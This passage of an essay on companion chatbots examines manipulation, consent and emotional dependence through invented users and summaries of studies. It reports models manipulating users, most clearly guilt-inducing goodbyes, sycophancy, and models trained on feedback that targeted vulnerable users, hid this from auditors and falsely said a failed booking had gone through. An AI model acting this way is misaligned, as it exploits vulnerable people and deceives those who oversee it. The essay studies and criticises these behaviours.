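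There is some evidence about the effect of disclosing a nudge. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics and explained its hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw no labels. But disclosure did not eliminate the influence, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The labels were also prominent and appeared beside the messages, so a sentence in the terms of service would probably have much less effect.

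Ruth, another invented user, writes melodramas with her chatbot and has asked it to play a lover who begs her not to board a ship. The scene stirs strong feelings in her, as she wanted, and the encyclopedia suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama isn't wrong at all. Suppose she then types that she is going to bed, and the lover begs her to stay up. The pleading now affects a decision in her own life, and her request for a story doesn't obviously cover it.

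Unintended manipulation is probably the most important case for chatbots. Suppose a company rewards its system with one point for each minute a user stays after a reply. A plain good night keeps people for 1 minute on average and a reply that sounds hurt keeps them for 9, so training favours hurt replies, even though no one at the company wrote or requested them. To test whether the pattern is accidental, researchers could change which replies keep users longest and continue the training. If jokes began to keep users longer than hurt replies did, and the system switched to jokes, that would show the hurt replies were not accidental.

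Even if only a being with intentions can manipulate, as some philosophers would still say, a human manipulator may need less intention than this suggests. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting what one wants from somebody while being reckless about how. This describes the company well, since it wants longer sessions and has not taken much care over how its system produces them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests attributing intent through the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, as in negligence. Once staff have seen the pattern in their own data and left it alone, they can no longer call it an accident.

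For a question about consent, the most useful definition of manipulation is influence that subverts reason, whether intentionally or through carelessness, because consent depends on judgement. By this standard, Dennis might reasonably feel some regret at ending a pleasant evening, but not guilt about injuring his companion, provided that the software isn't injured. Defining manipulation as hidden influence probably covers part of the case too. Dennis can see that the chatbot is pressing him to stay, but he can't see that training for longer sessions produced the reply. If he could, he might shrug the reply off.

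### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree on how to define manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. The report contrasts this with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs, but notes that researchers disagree about how to draw the line in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by damage to the capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises an undisclosed objective that the user has not consented to, though an act need not have every feature in its taxonomy to count as manipulation. It also treats an act as more serious when the user is vulnerable, the outcome is hard to reverse, or one side has much more power. Vulnerability and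 unequal power both apply in Dennis's case.

The disagreement causes practical problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation would probably also restrict useful educational and emotional applications. A developer that trains a model to protect users' wellbeing has to choose between what users want at the moment and what they say they want after reflection. A broad ban on "manipulation" would leave staff unsure what it covers, but a rule about a single practice, such as how a model responds to a goodbye, can describe the behaviour without using the word. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends a similar approach. She argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature people object to and asking whether it is really a problem.

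### From manipulation to missing consent

The feature that matters here is the effect on judgement, and it supports a short argument:

1. Consent justifies a practice only if people give it through their own judgement about that practice.
2. A company that manipulates people into staying impairs their judgement about the practice that keeps them there.
3. Therefore, continued use that a company obtains by manipulation is not consent to that practice.

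As noted earlier, renewal is poor evidence of approval when leaving is painful. Manipulation can also change what people think, so even a sincere yes may not count as consent.

People can agree in advance to influence that will later work around their judgement. A woman might ask an app to nag her into practising the piano, and she would then have little reason to complain when it does. Carroll and colleagues accept that someone could consent to a recommender system steering them towards more mathematics. In both cases the person has thought about the influence beforehand, and it serves an aim of their own. A company might say that its users agreed in advance too, but Dennis's terms didn't cover goodbyes. Even a clause about "engaging features" would change little, since he could not have guessed from it what would happen at bedtime. Advance agreement also has to leave the person a way to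 withdraw, which the goodbye message makes harder.

A party that has impaired someone's judgement has a much weaker claim to rely on that person's consent. This answers another objection, that nobody's judgement is perfect and hardly any consent would survive if every flaw cancelled it. People who join a gym in January because they are too optimistic are still held to the contract, but the gym didn't cause their optimism. Medical ethicists widely accept the same principle for patients, and hold that manipulation can invalidate consent to treatment.

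Some critics dispute that manipulation impairs judgement. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his co-authors, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign, as in courtship. But the argument here doesn't require a general loss of autonomy. Dennis can manage his work, money and divorce well and still briefly misjudge whether to log off. The demand for evidence is fair, because nobody can tell from the wording of a message how it affects a particular user.

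Users can enjoy an emotional goodbye and still not approve of it on reflection. Dennis can be touched by the message at midnight and wish the next morning that the app wouldn't send it. Companies will still cite users' enjoyment as evidence, and if 80 per cent of them like the message, it may seem condescending to call their judgement impaired. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If Dennis says five hours and spends twenty, his fondness for the message doesn't settle whether he was manipulated. But if he learns how the company trained the replies, thinks it over away from the app, and still wants them, that would be good evidence that nobody had manipulated him, and the company should be able to rely on it.

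Even if both premises are true, Dennis might have stayed anyway. In that case, the company didn't obtain his forty minutes by manipulation, and the conclusion doesn't apply to those minutes. But this helps the company less than it seems. Suppose that when 1,000 users say good night, 100 stay if the reply is plain and 300 stay if it sounds hurt. About 200 of the 300 then stayed because of the message, and nobody can say which 200, so the company can't cite all 300 as people who approve of its methods.

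The argument so far shows only that Dennis's staying cannot justify the message. It does not show that the message is wrong, and his agreement to the monthly price may be sound. The company could still try to justify the message without his consent, as a surgeon can justify operating on an unconscious patient.

### Three rules for a goodbye

Scanlon's test is one way to decide whether such a justification succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon condemns manipulation as a way to create false beliefs and expectations. But his test applies to any rule that someone could reasonably reject, so it also covers pressure that involves no lie. A person has good grounds to reject a rule if it burdens them heavily and some alternative would burden nobody as much.

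The clinging rule lets a chatbot make users feel guilty for leaving. Under the plain rule, the chatbot can be as warm as the company likes, but it must accept every goodbye and may not ask the user to stay or blame them for leaving. The safety rule is the same, except that if the user has shown signs of being in danger, the chatbot may ask once whether they are safe and direct them to human help.

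Dennis has the strongest complaint against the clinging rule. He had decided to go to sleep, and the company's product used his loneliness to change his mind. Scanlon's test applies to the rule as a whole, so Dennis may object to all the nights he would spend under it, even if losing forty minutes once seems trivial. At forty minutes a night, two hundred nights come to about 133 hours, taken from sleep and from calls to his sister, who also has a complaint.

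The company objects to the other two rules because they would cost it money, and those losses count because they fall on its owners and staff. However, competitors would have to follow the same rules, so the company wouldn't lose customers to a rival with a clingier chatbot. It would lose income only from time that users had already decided to spend elsewhere, and it seems to have little claim to that income. Its better objection is that the rules could be vague. If staff can't tell whether "Sleep well, I enjoyed this" is a breach, they may remove all warmth to be safe. Careful drafting can mostly solve this by forbidding only requests to stay and statements that make the user responsible for the chatbot's feelings.

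Ruth's complaint is harder to answer. She likes characters who mind when she leaves, and she would find a lover who was cheerful at every parting unconvincing. She is an adult, she knows she is talking to software, and she sleeps well. She may reasonably ask why her fiction should be flatter because somebody else is lonely. Even if more people are like Dennis than like her, that wouldn't answer her complaint, because Scanlon's theory doesn't allow different people's complaints to be added together.

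The answer is that the rule applies to the user's goodbye, and not to goodbyes inside the story. Ruth's lover can plead on the dock for as long as she wants. When Ruth herself is leaving, the chatbot has to let her go. She loses the pleading at one moment of the evening, and that is the same moment at which it costs Dennis his sleep. Her loss is real but smaller than his. (She might ask for an exception that she could switch on in the settings on a calm afternoon. The test gives no confident answer here, because Dennis could switch it on as well, and a lot depends on how people like him would use it.)

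That leaves the plain rule and the safety rule. When Dennis writes that he sees no reason to wake up tomorrow, the plain rule requires the chatbot to let him leave without asking him a question. He could complain that this rule puts his life at risk. The main complaint against the safety rule comes from people who are asked the question unnecessarily. Suppose the chatbot asks it by mistake after 200 of every 10,000 goodbyes, and each mistake takes ten seconds. The mistakes waste about 33 minutes in total, but each person can complain only of losing ten seconds, which is far less than Dennis might lose.

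A company could misuse the exception by asking everybody, every night, whether they are really all right, so the safety rule requires signs of danger and allows only one question. With those limits, it is the only one of the three rules that survives.

### What bargaining would choose

Plain bargaining can give a different result. The table adds the safety rule to the earlier invented example. Dennis gets slightly more under the safety rule than under the plain rule, and the company gets slightly less because the checks cost something. As before, the parties settle on the rule with the largest product of their gains over having no deal.

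| | Clinging rule | Plain rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (company, Dennis) | 7, 2 | 5, 5 | 4.9, 5.5 |
| Product if neither has a fallback | 14 | 25 | 26.95 |
| Product if the company's fallback is worth 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.95 |
| Product if, in addition, having no deal costs Dennis 2 | 12 | 7 | 6.75 |

If neither side has a fallback, the two sides choose the safety rule, which is also the result of Scanlon's test. If the company can walk away more easily, they choose the clinging rule.

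Suppose, as in the last row, that seven months of emotional goodbyes have made Dennis so attached that having no deal would leave him worse off than before he subscribed. Any deal then looks better to him by comparison, and the clinging rule's lead over the plain rule grows from 1 to 5. The company has improved its bargaining position by making him more dependent. Levine and her co-authors describe an ideal negotiation in which the parties may not manipulate each other, but this doesn't help Dennis if the manipulation took place before the negotiation began. Scanlon's test avoids this problem because Dennis's dependence strengthens his complaint and gives the company no extra claim.

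### Manipulating the agreement itself

Manipulation could also affect how people decide which rules a product should follow. Suppose a legislature proposes the safety rule, and Dennis asks his chatbot what it thinks. The chatbot replies that some people want to change it so that it can no longer care about him. He writes to his representative to oppose the bill. The company will present his letter as public opinion, although its own product influenced what he wrote.

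Susser and colleagues regard online manipulation as a threat to liberal democracy, which depends on respect for people's autonomy. Manipulation endangers a social contract more than a single bad rule does. People can repeal a bad rule if they can still judge it clearly and discuss it with each other, but if manipulation has distorted the discussion, they may never realize that a rule needs repealing.

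Experiments suggest that AI systems can shift opinions on public questions. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of 76,977 people in which conversations with AI moved views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another study, of 25,982 people, a text written by AI moved views by 9 points and one written by a human moved them by 8. Both studies measured persuasion of any kind, including honest argument. A third study comes closer to manipulation. When 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI assistant, their beliefs moved by 13 points in about five minutes, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the bias. People who use an assistant to write comments for a public consultation on AI could be influenced in much the same way.

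Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and people also hear opposing views. But a company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people can reach them easily, and a person who trusts that chatbot may not look for a second opinion. That is a reason to watch for this kind of influence, though not evidence that any developer has used it.

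*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. In politics, one way to do this is to control the choices people are offered, which does not require working on their minds directly. The political scientist William Riker called this "structuring the world so you can win". For example, a company might run a consultation that asks whether chatbots should be "warm" or "cold" when a user leaves. Most people would choose warm, but they could not choose a friendly good night that lets the user go. The result could favour the company even if every participant reasoned perfectly well, so the people who write the questions need as much scrutiny as the participants.

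Accusations of manipulation can corrupt the process too. The encyclopedia describes a worry that experts may call people manipulated just because they make choices the experts find irrational. A regulator who favoured the safety rule could dismiss every user who opposed it as a victim of the app. Ruth would be right to resent that. To discount her view fairly, the regulator would need evidence, beyond her disagreement, that something had distorted her judgement about the rule.

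## How chatbots come to foster dependence, and what studies of users find

A regulator needs evidence of how chatbots affect users before it can say that a chatbot has distorted someone's judgement. Researchers have collected a fair amount of this evidence since 2024, but much of it is easy to misread because people use "dependence" to mean several different things.

### Why hours of use prove little

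Heavy use means a lot of use. A translator who works with an AI assistant for six hours a day is a heavy user, but she may never think about it in the evening. Attachment is an emotional bond, and one sign of it is sadness when a conversation ends. A widower who chats with a companion chatbot for ten minutes each morning may be attached to it without being harmed. Reliance means depending on a chatbot for something, such as advice, and it is sensible if the advice is good. Emotional over-engagement is emotionally driven use that continues against a person's considered wishes or harms their wellbeing or relationships. Dennis's extra forty minutes are a possible example, and the calls he no longer makes to his sister may be a more serious one.

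Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measure emotional dependence and problematic use separately. They score emotional dependence by how distressed people feel when apart from the chatbot and how much they think they need it, and problematic use by whether use is excessive and compulsive and has bad consequences. They also warn that heavy use alone cannot explain how people fare. In research on video games, intensely involved players have fared better than lonely players who play casually.

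Hours of use are also a misleading measure because loneliness can cause heavy use as well as result from it. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, but lonely people use it for 40 minutes a day and everyone else uses it for 10. A survey would show that heavy users are much lonelier than light users, and a newspaper could easily report that the chatbot had made them lonely.

Psychologists disagree about what to call the bond people form with chatbots. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School thinks attachment science, which studies how people bond with those they turn to for comfort, explains it best, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more cautious review of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with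 robots and chatbots, but think the evidence is not enough to show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In judging how a company may treat Dennis, the diagnosis matters less than whether he would, on reflection, rather spend his evenings differently, and whether the product makes that harder.

### What training rewards

A developer can make users dependent on a chatbot without intending to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests different farewells on 900 users with ordinary social lives and 100 who are very lonely, and keeps the farewell that brings the most users back the next day. After a plain good night, 60 per cent of each group returns. A guilt-inducing farewell annoys some of the ordinary users, so only 59 per cent of that group returns, but 95 per cent of the lonely group does. The company keeps the guilt-inducing farewell because it brings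 back 626 users instead of 600.

An evening that ends with a plain good night adds 1 point to any user's wellbeing. An evening that ends with guilt adds 0.9 points for an ordinary user but subtracts 4 points for a lonely user, who loses sleep and sees less of other people.

| Farewell | Ordinary users who return | Lonely users who return | Total returns | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain for everyone | 540 | 60 | 600 | 1,000 |
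| Guilt for everyone | 531 | 95 | 626 | 410 |
| Guilt for lonely users only | 540 | 95 | 635 | 500 |

A program that adjusts a chatbot to increase return visits would choose a guilt-inducing farewell for every user over a plain one, and total wellbeing would fall by more than half. If the program could tell which users were lonely, it would get even more return visits by using guilt only on them. All the harm would then fall on those hundred users, while the other nine in ten would notice nothing.

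With wellbeing included, the plain farewell would score higher than the targeted one, even if a point of wellbeing counted for only slightly more than 0.07 of a visit. But the company's servers automatically record every visit and don't record how Dennis slept.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that this kind of targeting can emerge from training. They further trained a small language model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations about personal problems, some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it. In another setting, where a ticket-booking tool had failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.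 Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent were, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else. An auditor who typed "good night" from a thousand ordinary accounts could therefore miss the harmful behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed nothing wrong. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's results on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

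The experiment's main weakness is its artificial users. A second language model supplied the ratings, and the background of each susceptible user implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real customers don't come with such descriptions, but a company that holds seven months of Dennis's conversations has much more information about him than a short description would provide. Williams and his co-authors showed what training on approval can do, but they did not measure how often commercial training does it.

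OpenAI had a milder form of the problem in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

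The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had made several changes to the training at once. User ratings weakened the main reward signal, which had helped keep the model from being too agreeable, and ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style before the release, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the results of its usual evaluations and small user trials were positive. Measuring whether users are pleased is a poor way to detect that a model has been trained to please them.

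Those models are now old. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 on 100 prompts. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion or claiming to have lived through something. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. They measure companionable behaviour rather than flattery, and they stop at 2025, so they cannot show whether the models of late 2026 are more or less sycophantic than the one OpenAI withdrew.

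### Human-like cues, memory and income

A chatbot's human-like behaviour can make people feel responsible for it. Fang and her co-authors cite research on Replika, a popular companion app, in which emotionally dependent users often saw the chatbot as having needs that they had to look after. The message that kept Dennis up draws on the same feeling of responsibility.

Some users also react to changes in a chatbot in ways similar to grief. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users reported such reactions when Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports the same response among some users of AI companions after a personality update. Users can therefore lose something they are attached to when a developer changes the product, even if they haven't cancelled the service.

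The evidence on memory is mixed. Memory strengthened the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. But when Kirk and her co-authors gave some people a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations, memory had little effect on most of the outcomes measured. Even people whose chatbot had no memory found warm, sociable versions more personalised than cold ones. Memory may matter more over longer periods, when people like Dennis have more to lose by leaving.

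De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which reward companies for keeping users. Subscriptions tend to cost $10 to $20 a month, according to Scientific American, and Replika charges for some relationship types, such as partner or spouse.

These sources of income create somewhat different incentives. An app that shows advertisements earns more for each extra minute of use. Dennis pays a flat fee, so his forty minutes bring in nothing directly and use some of the company's computing power. The company gains only if the habit makes him more likely to renew. A subscription business therefore has less reason to prolong any one evening's use, but just as much reason to make users feel that leaving for good would be a loss.

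### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which gives an app a convenient moment to intervene. Across the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and his co-authors examined, the share containing a goodbye ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent. It rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app, or 1,200 in total. Two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. They counted replies that suggested the user was leaving too soon, pressed for an answer, or implied that the chatbot would suffer, among others. (Some of these might not count as manipulation if it means subverting reason.)

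In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies met the description, which is the source of the "more than 37 per cent" in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies, which shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without them. Including it lowers the overall share to 31 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and at the time it carried no advertisements and sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that companies use the tactic to make money, but a single app that differs from the others in several ways cannot prove it.

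The pleading started after only four exchanges, so it doesn't require a long relationship. But the audit's "users" were software with new accounts or fresh conversations, so it cannot show what the same apps write to someone like Dennis.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers ran experiments with American adults. Their abstract lists four preregistered experiments (ones with a plan fixed in advance), but the paper describes three. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the third, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of six replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

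| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

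All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, must refer to the number of messages, because the time people stayed rose about sixfold at most. The most effective tactic added only 82 seconds on average. That is a small effect, but the participants had used the chatbot for just 15 minutes and were paid to take part.

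Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Across all the tactics, anger helped explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. People repeated that they wanted to leave in about three-quarters of these conversations, and were polite about it in 43 per cent. One person reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

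The reply most like Dennis's, in which the chatbot needs the user, was the weakest of the five at keeping people. It also raised their intention to quit from 46 to 70, so it looks bad for business with new customers. Guilt explained none of the effect, as the researchers had expected with strangers. Guilt may be much more powerful after seven months, but they did not test this. Their second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity tactic worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, but both chats were too short to show much about a long relationship.

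The curiosity tactic is more worrying than the pleading because it kept people longest and did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. (The plain reply in the third experiment, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather curt, which may have hidden a small increase.) A company that tests farewells on real customers will probably end up using a tactic like this. A rule that forbids only asking users to stay and trying to make them feel guilty would not clearly cover it.

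HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of this research, reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent, which gives them some natural protection. But the curiosity tactic is polite and easy to mistake for an afterthought, so many people will not notice the intent. The intentions to quit also concerned an imaginary app, and nobody tracked whether real customers cancelled.

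### A month with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment comes from Kirk and her colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. They adjusted the warmth of the model Llama-3.1-70B using a "steering vector", a pattern of internal activity that researchers can add to a model or subtract from it. Adding this vector made the model more personal and emotional, subtracting it made the model more formal, and the researchers could vary the warmth by degrees.

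Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

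At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. But people with a warm version became more attached. Over the month, they reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting increased from week to week, faster with the warm versions, while the feeling of being understood declined.

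Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more and more while enjoying it less. In the trial, 23 per cent of participants showed a mild form of this pattern. This is not a diagnosis, and some would have shown the pattern by chance because people's ratings fluctuate. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, about one more did.

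Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version of the model, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than that moderately warm version. A developer that made such a model slightly warmer might therefore increase attachment, and the people testing it would probably say they liked the change.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's health after a month. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from each other. The estimated effect on emotional health, which covers depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was zero, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, including loneliness, it was 0.04, which could easily be chance. Critics and makers of companion chatbots can both fairly cite these results, since the attachment brought no measurable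 benefit or harm on average.

The topic of conversation had a slight effect on emotional health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. The researchers think the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, because that group did about as well as people who had only one conversation, while the politics group did better. But that comparison is weaker because they did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

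The warm versions also raised people's impression that AI seems conscious by 11 points and their belief that it really is conscious by 5. A message that makes a user feel guilty for leaving should work better on someone who thinks the chatbot can be hurt. A company with a warm chatbot may therefore be strengthening the belief that its guilt-inducing farewells exploit.

The most practical finding for developers is that people's first impressions of a chatbot poorly predict what they will think of it a month later. Training usually relies on people's ratings of single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

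### Loneliness and time spent with AI

Fang and her co-authors, who work at MIT and OpenAI, ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

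At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people who typed, and people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. This is surprising if one expects a more human-like chatbot to produce more dependence. Both voice groups were also slightly less lonely, but the advantages faded among people who talked for longer. These results are less reliable than a plain comparison of randomly assigned groups because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the engaging voice itself increased to about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

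Kirk's results don't really contradict this. Her team varied how personal the model's behaviour was, while Fang's team mainly compared speech with text, and the text version was in some ways more emotional. It gave more empathetic replies, and people told it more about themselves. The content of a chatbot's replies may matter more than whether it speaks them aloud.

The best-known finding from Fang's trial is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and had higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Use was also light by Dennis's standards. The average was 5.3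 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

People who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. This is consistent with the worry that affection leads users to give a company trust it has not earned, but trust might equally lead to dependence, or a third factor might cause both.

A study of AI companion users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with smaller social networks (Stanford University, 2026). The link was strongest for those who had come mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with their companions also tended to have lower wellbeing, although confiding in other people usually improves it.

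Two of the researchers, Zhang and Zhao, suspect that chatbots are poor confidants because they cannot confide in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations. Another explanation is that unhappy people have more to confide. The study is correlational, so it can't distinguish between the two. Kirk's trial slightly supports Zhang and Zhao's explanation. It assigned topics at random, and participants given emotional topics had worse emotional health than those given politics. But the effect was tiny, and the chatbot was an adjusted general-purpose model rather than a commercial companion.

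*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) provides causal evidence by taking AI away. The experiment randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (estimated effect −0.10), and the estimate was −0.16 two weeks after people had gone back to using AI. During the break, the fourteen-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

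About 84 per cent of these participants said that they used AI most often for productivity, which suggests that most were not emotionally attached to it. When they couldn't use it, some asked other people for help with tasks that they would otherwise have given to an assistant. Participants knew that they were taking a break, and some may have made a special effort to see friends, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, an assistant can reduce people's contact with each other even if nobody becomes attached to it, and rules about companion chatbots would not address that.

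### Evidence that companions help

De Freitas, whose team documented the manipulative farewells, has also found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of the studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Fang and her co-authors cite several other studies in which short-term use reduced loneliness, and one suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide. In Kirk's trial, people felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but the advantage shrank over the month.

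Benefits and harms can also occur together. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found both. Dennis could be calmer than he was seven months ago but see less of his sister, and his overall wellbeing score might not change.

The average effect of zero in Kirk's trial may also hide large differences between people, with some gaining a good deal from a warm chatbot and others losing by it. The Stanford findings suggest that the most isolated people gain less than others, though they might be expected to gain the most because they have the fewest alternatives. But these findings are correlational, and people with few friends may have felt worse to begin with.

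If a conversation makes a bad night bearable, it has done the person some good, even if the benefit doesn't show up in a questionnaire four weeks later. That is a reason not to abolish companion chatbots, but it is not a reason to oppose a rule about how they respond when users say goodbye, because the comfort comes from the conversation and doesn't depend on making it hard to end.

The choice of comparison also matters. Kirk mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, Fang compared voice with text, and Zhao compared ordinary use of AI with a break from it. None of these trials compared seven months of evenings spent with a companion chatbot against what the same person would otherwise have done. Without the chatbot, Dennis might have called his sister, or he might have watched television alone.

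### Long-term use and severe harm

Kirk's and Fang's trials each lasted about four weeks and involved a few minutes of conversation a day. Most participants did not already have a companion chatbot. In Fang's trial, 71.5 per cent had never used one, and the average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. In Kirk's, 4 per cent, or about 80 people across all the versions, had been using AI every day for companionship or emotional support. These results may not apply to people who seek out a companion, choose its personality and talk to it for years.

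Trials of this size are also too small to detect rare, severe harm. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,028 participants would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including one such person, but a company with five million customers would have about 500 of them. Researchers also monitor participants' welfare, as Kirk's team did, which makes severe harm less likely in a trial than in ordinary use. They could not ethically spend a year testing a clingy chatbot on suicidal people.

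The evidence of severe harm therefore comes mostly from individual cases. Kirk and her co-authors mention the deaths of young users, which have led to lawsuits, and reports of mental health crises. These cases are good reason to think a chatbot can contribute to serious harm in vulnerable people. They don't show how often it does, because nobody knows how many people in a similar state used a chatbot and came through safely, or how many would have been in crisis anyway. De Freitas and his co-authors cite earlier work in which a small percentage of users of companion chatbots disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often responded inadequately or harmfully.

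Companies are much better placed to study long-term effects. They have years of conversations, they know who cancelled and who came back, and they can test a change on a random sample of customers. If a company replaced the clinging farewell with a plain one for half of its users and followed both groups for a year, it could learn more about those effects than any of these trials, provided it asked about sleep and friendships as well as counting visits. A study that large might also detect rare benefits, which small trials miss as easily as rare harms. If a chatbot kept one user in 10,000 from suicide, a month-long trial of 2,000 people would not show it.

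## What developers owe the people who rely on their systems

By the seventh month, the company may know more about how its app affects Dennis than he does. The law often deals with such an imbalance by imposing a fiduciary duty, which requires a party entrusted with discretion over another person's interests to act for that person's benefit.

### Doctors, trustees and information fiduciaries

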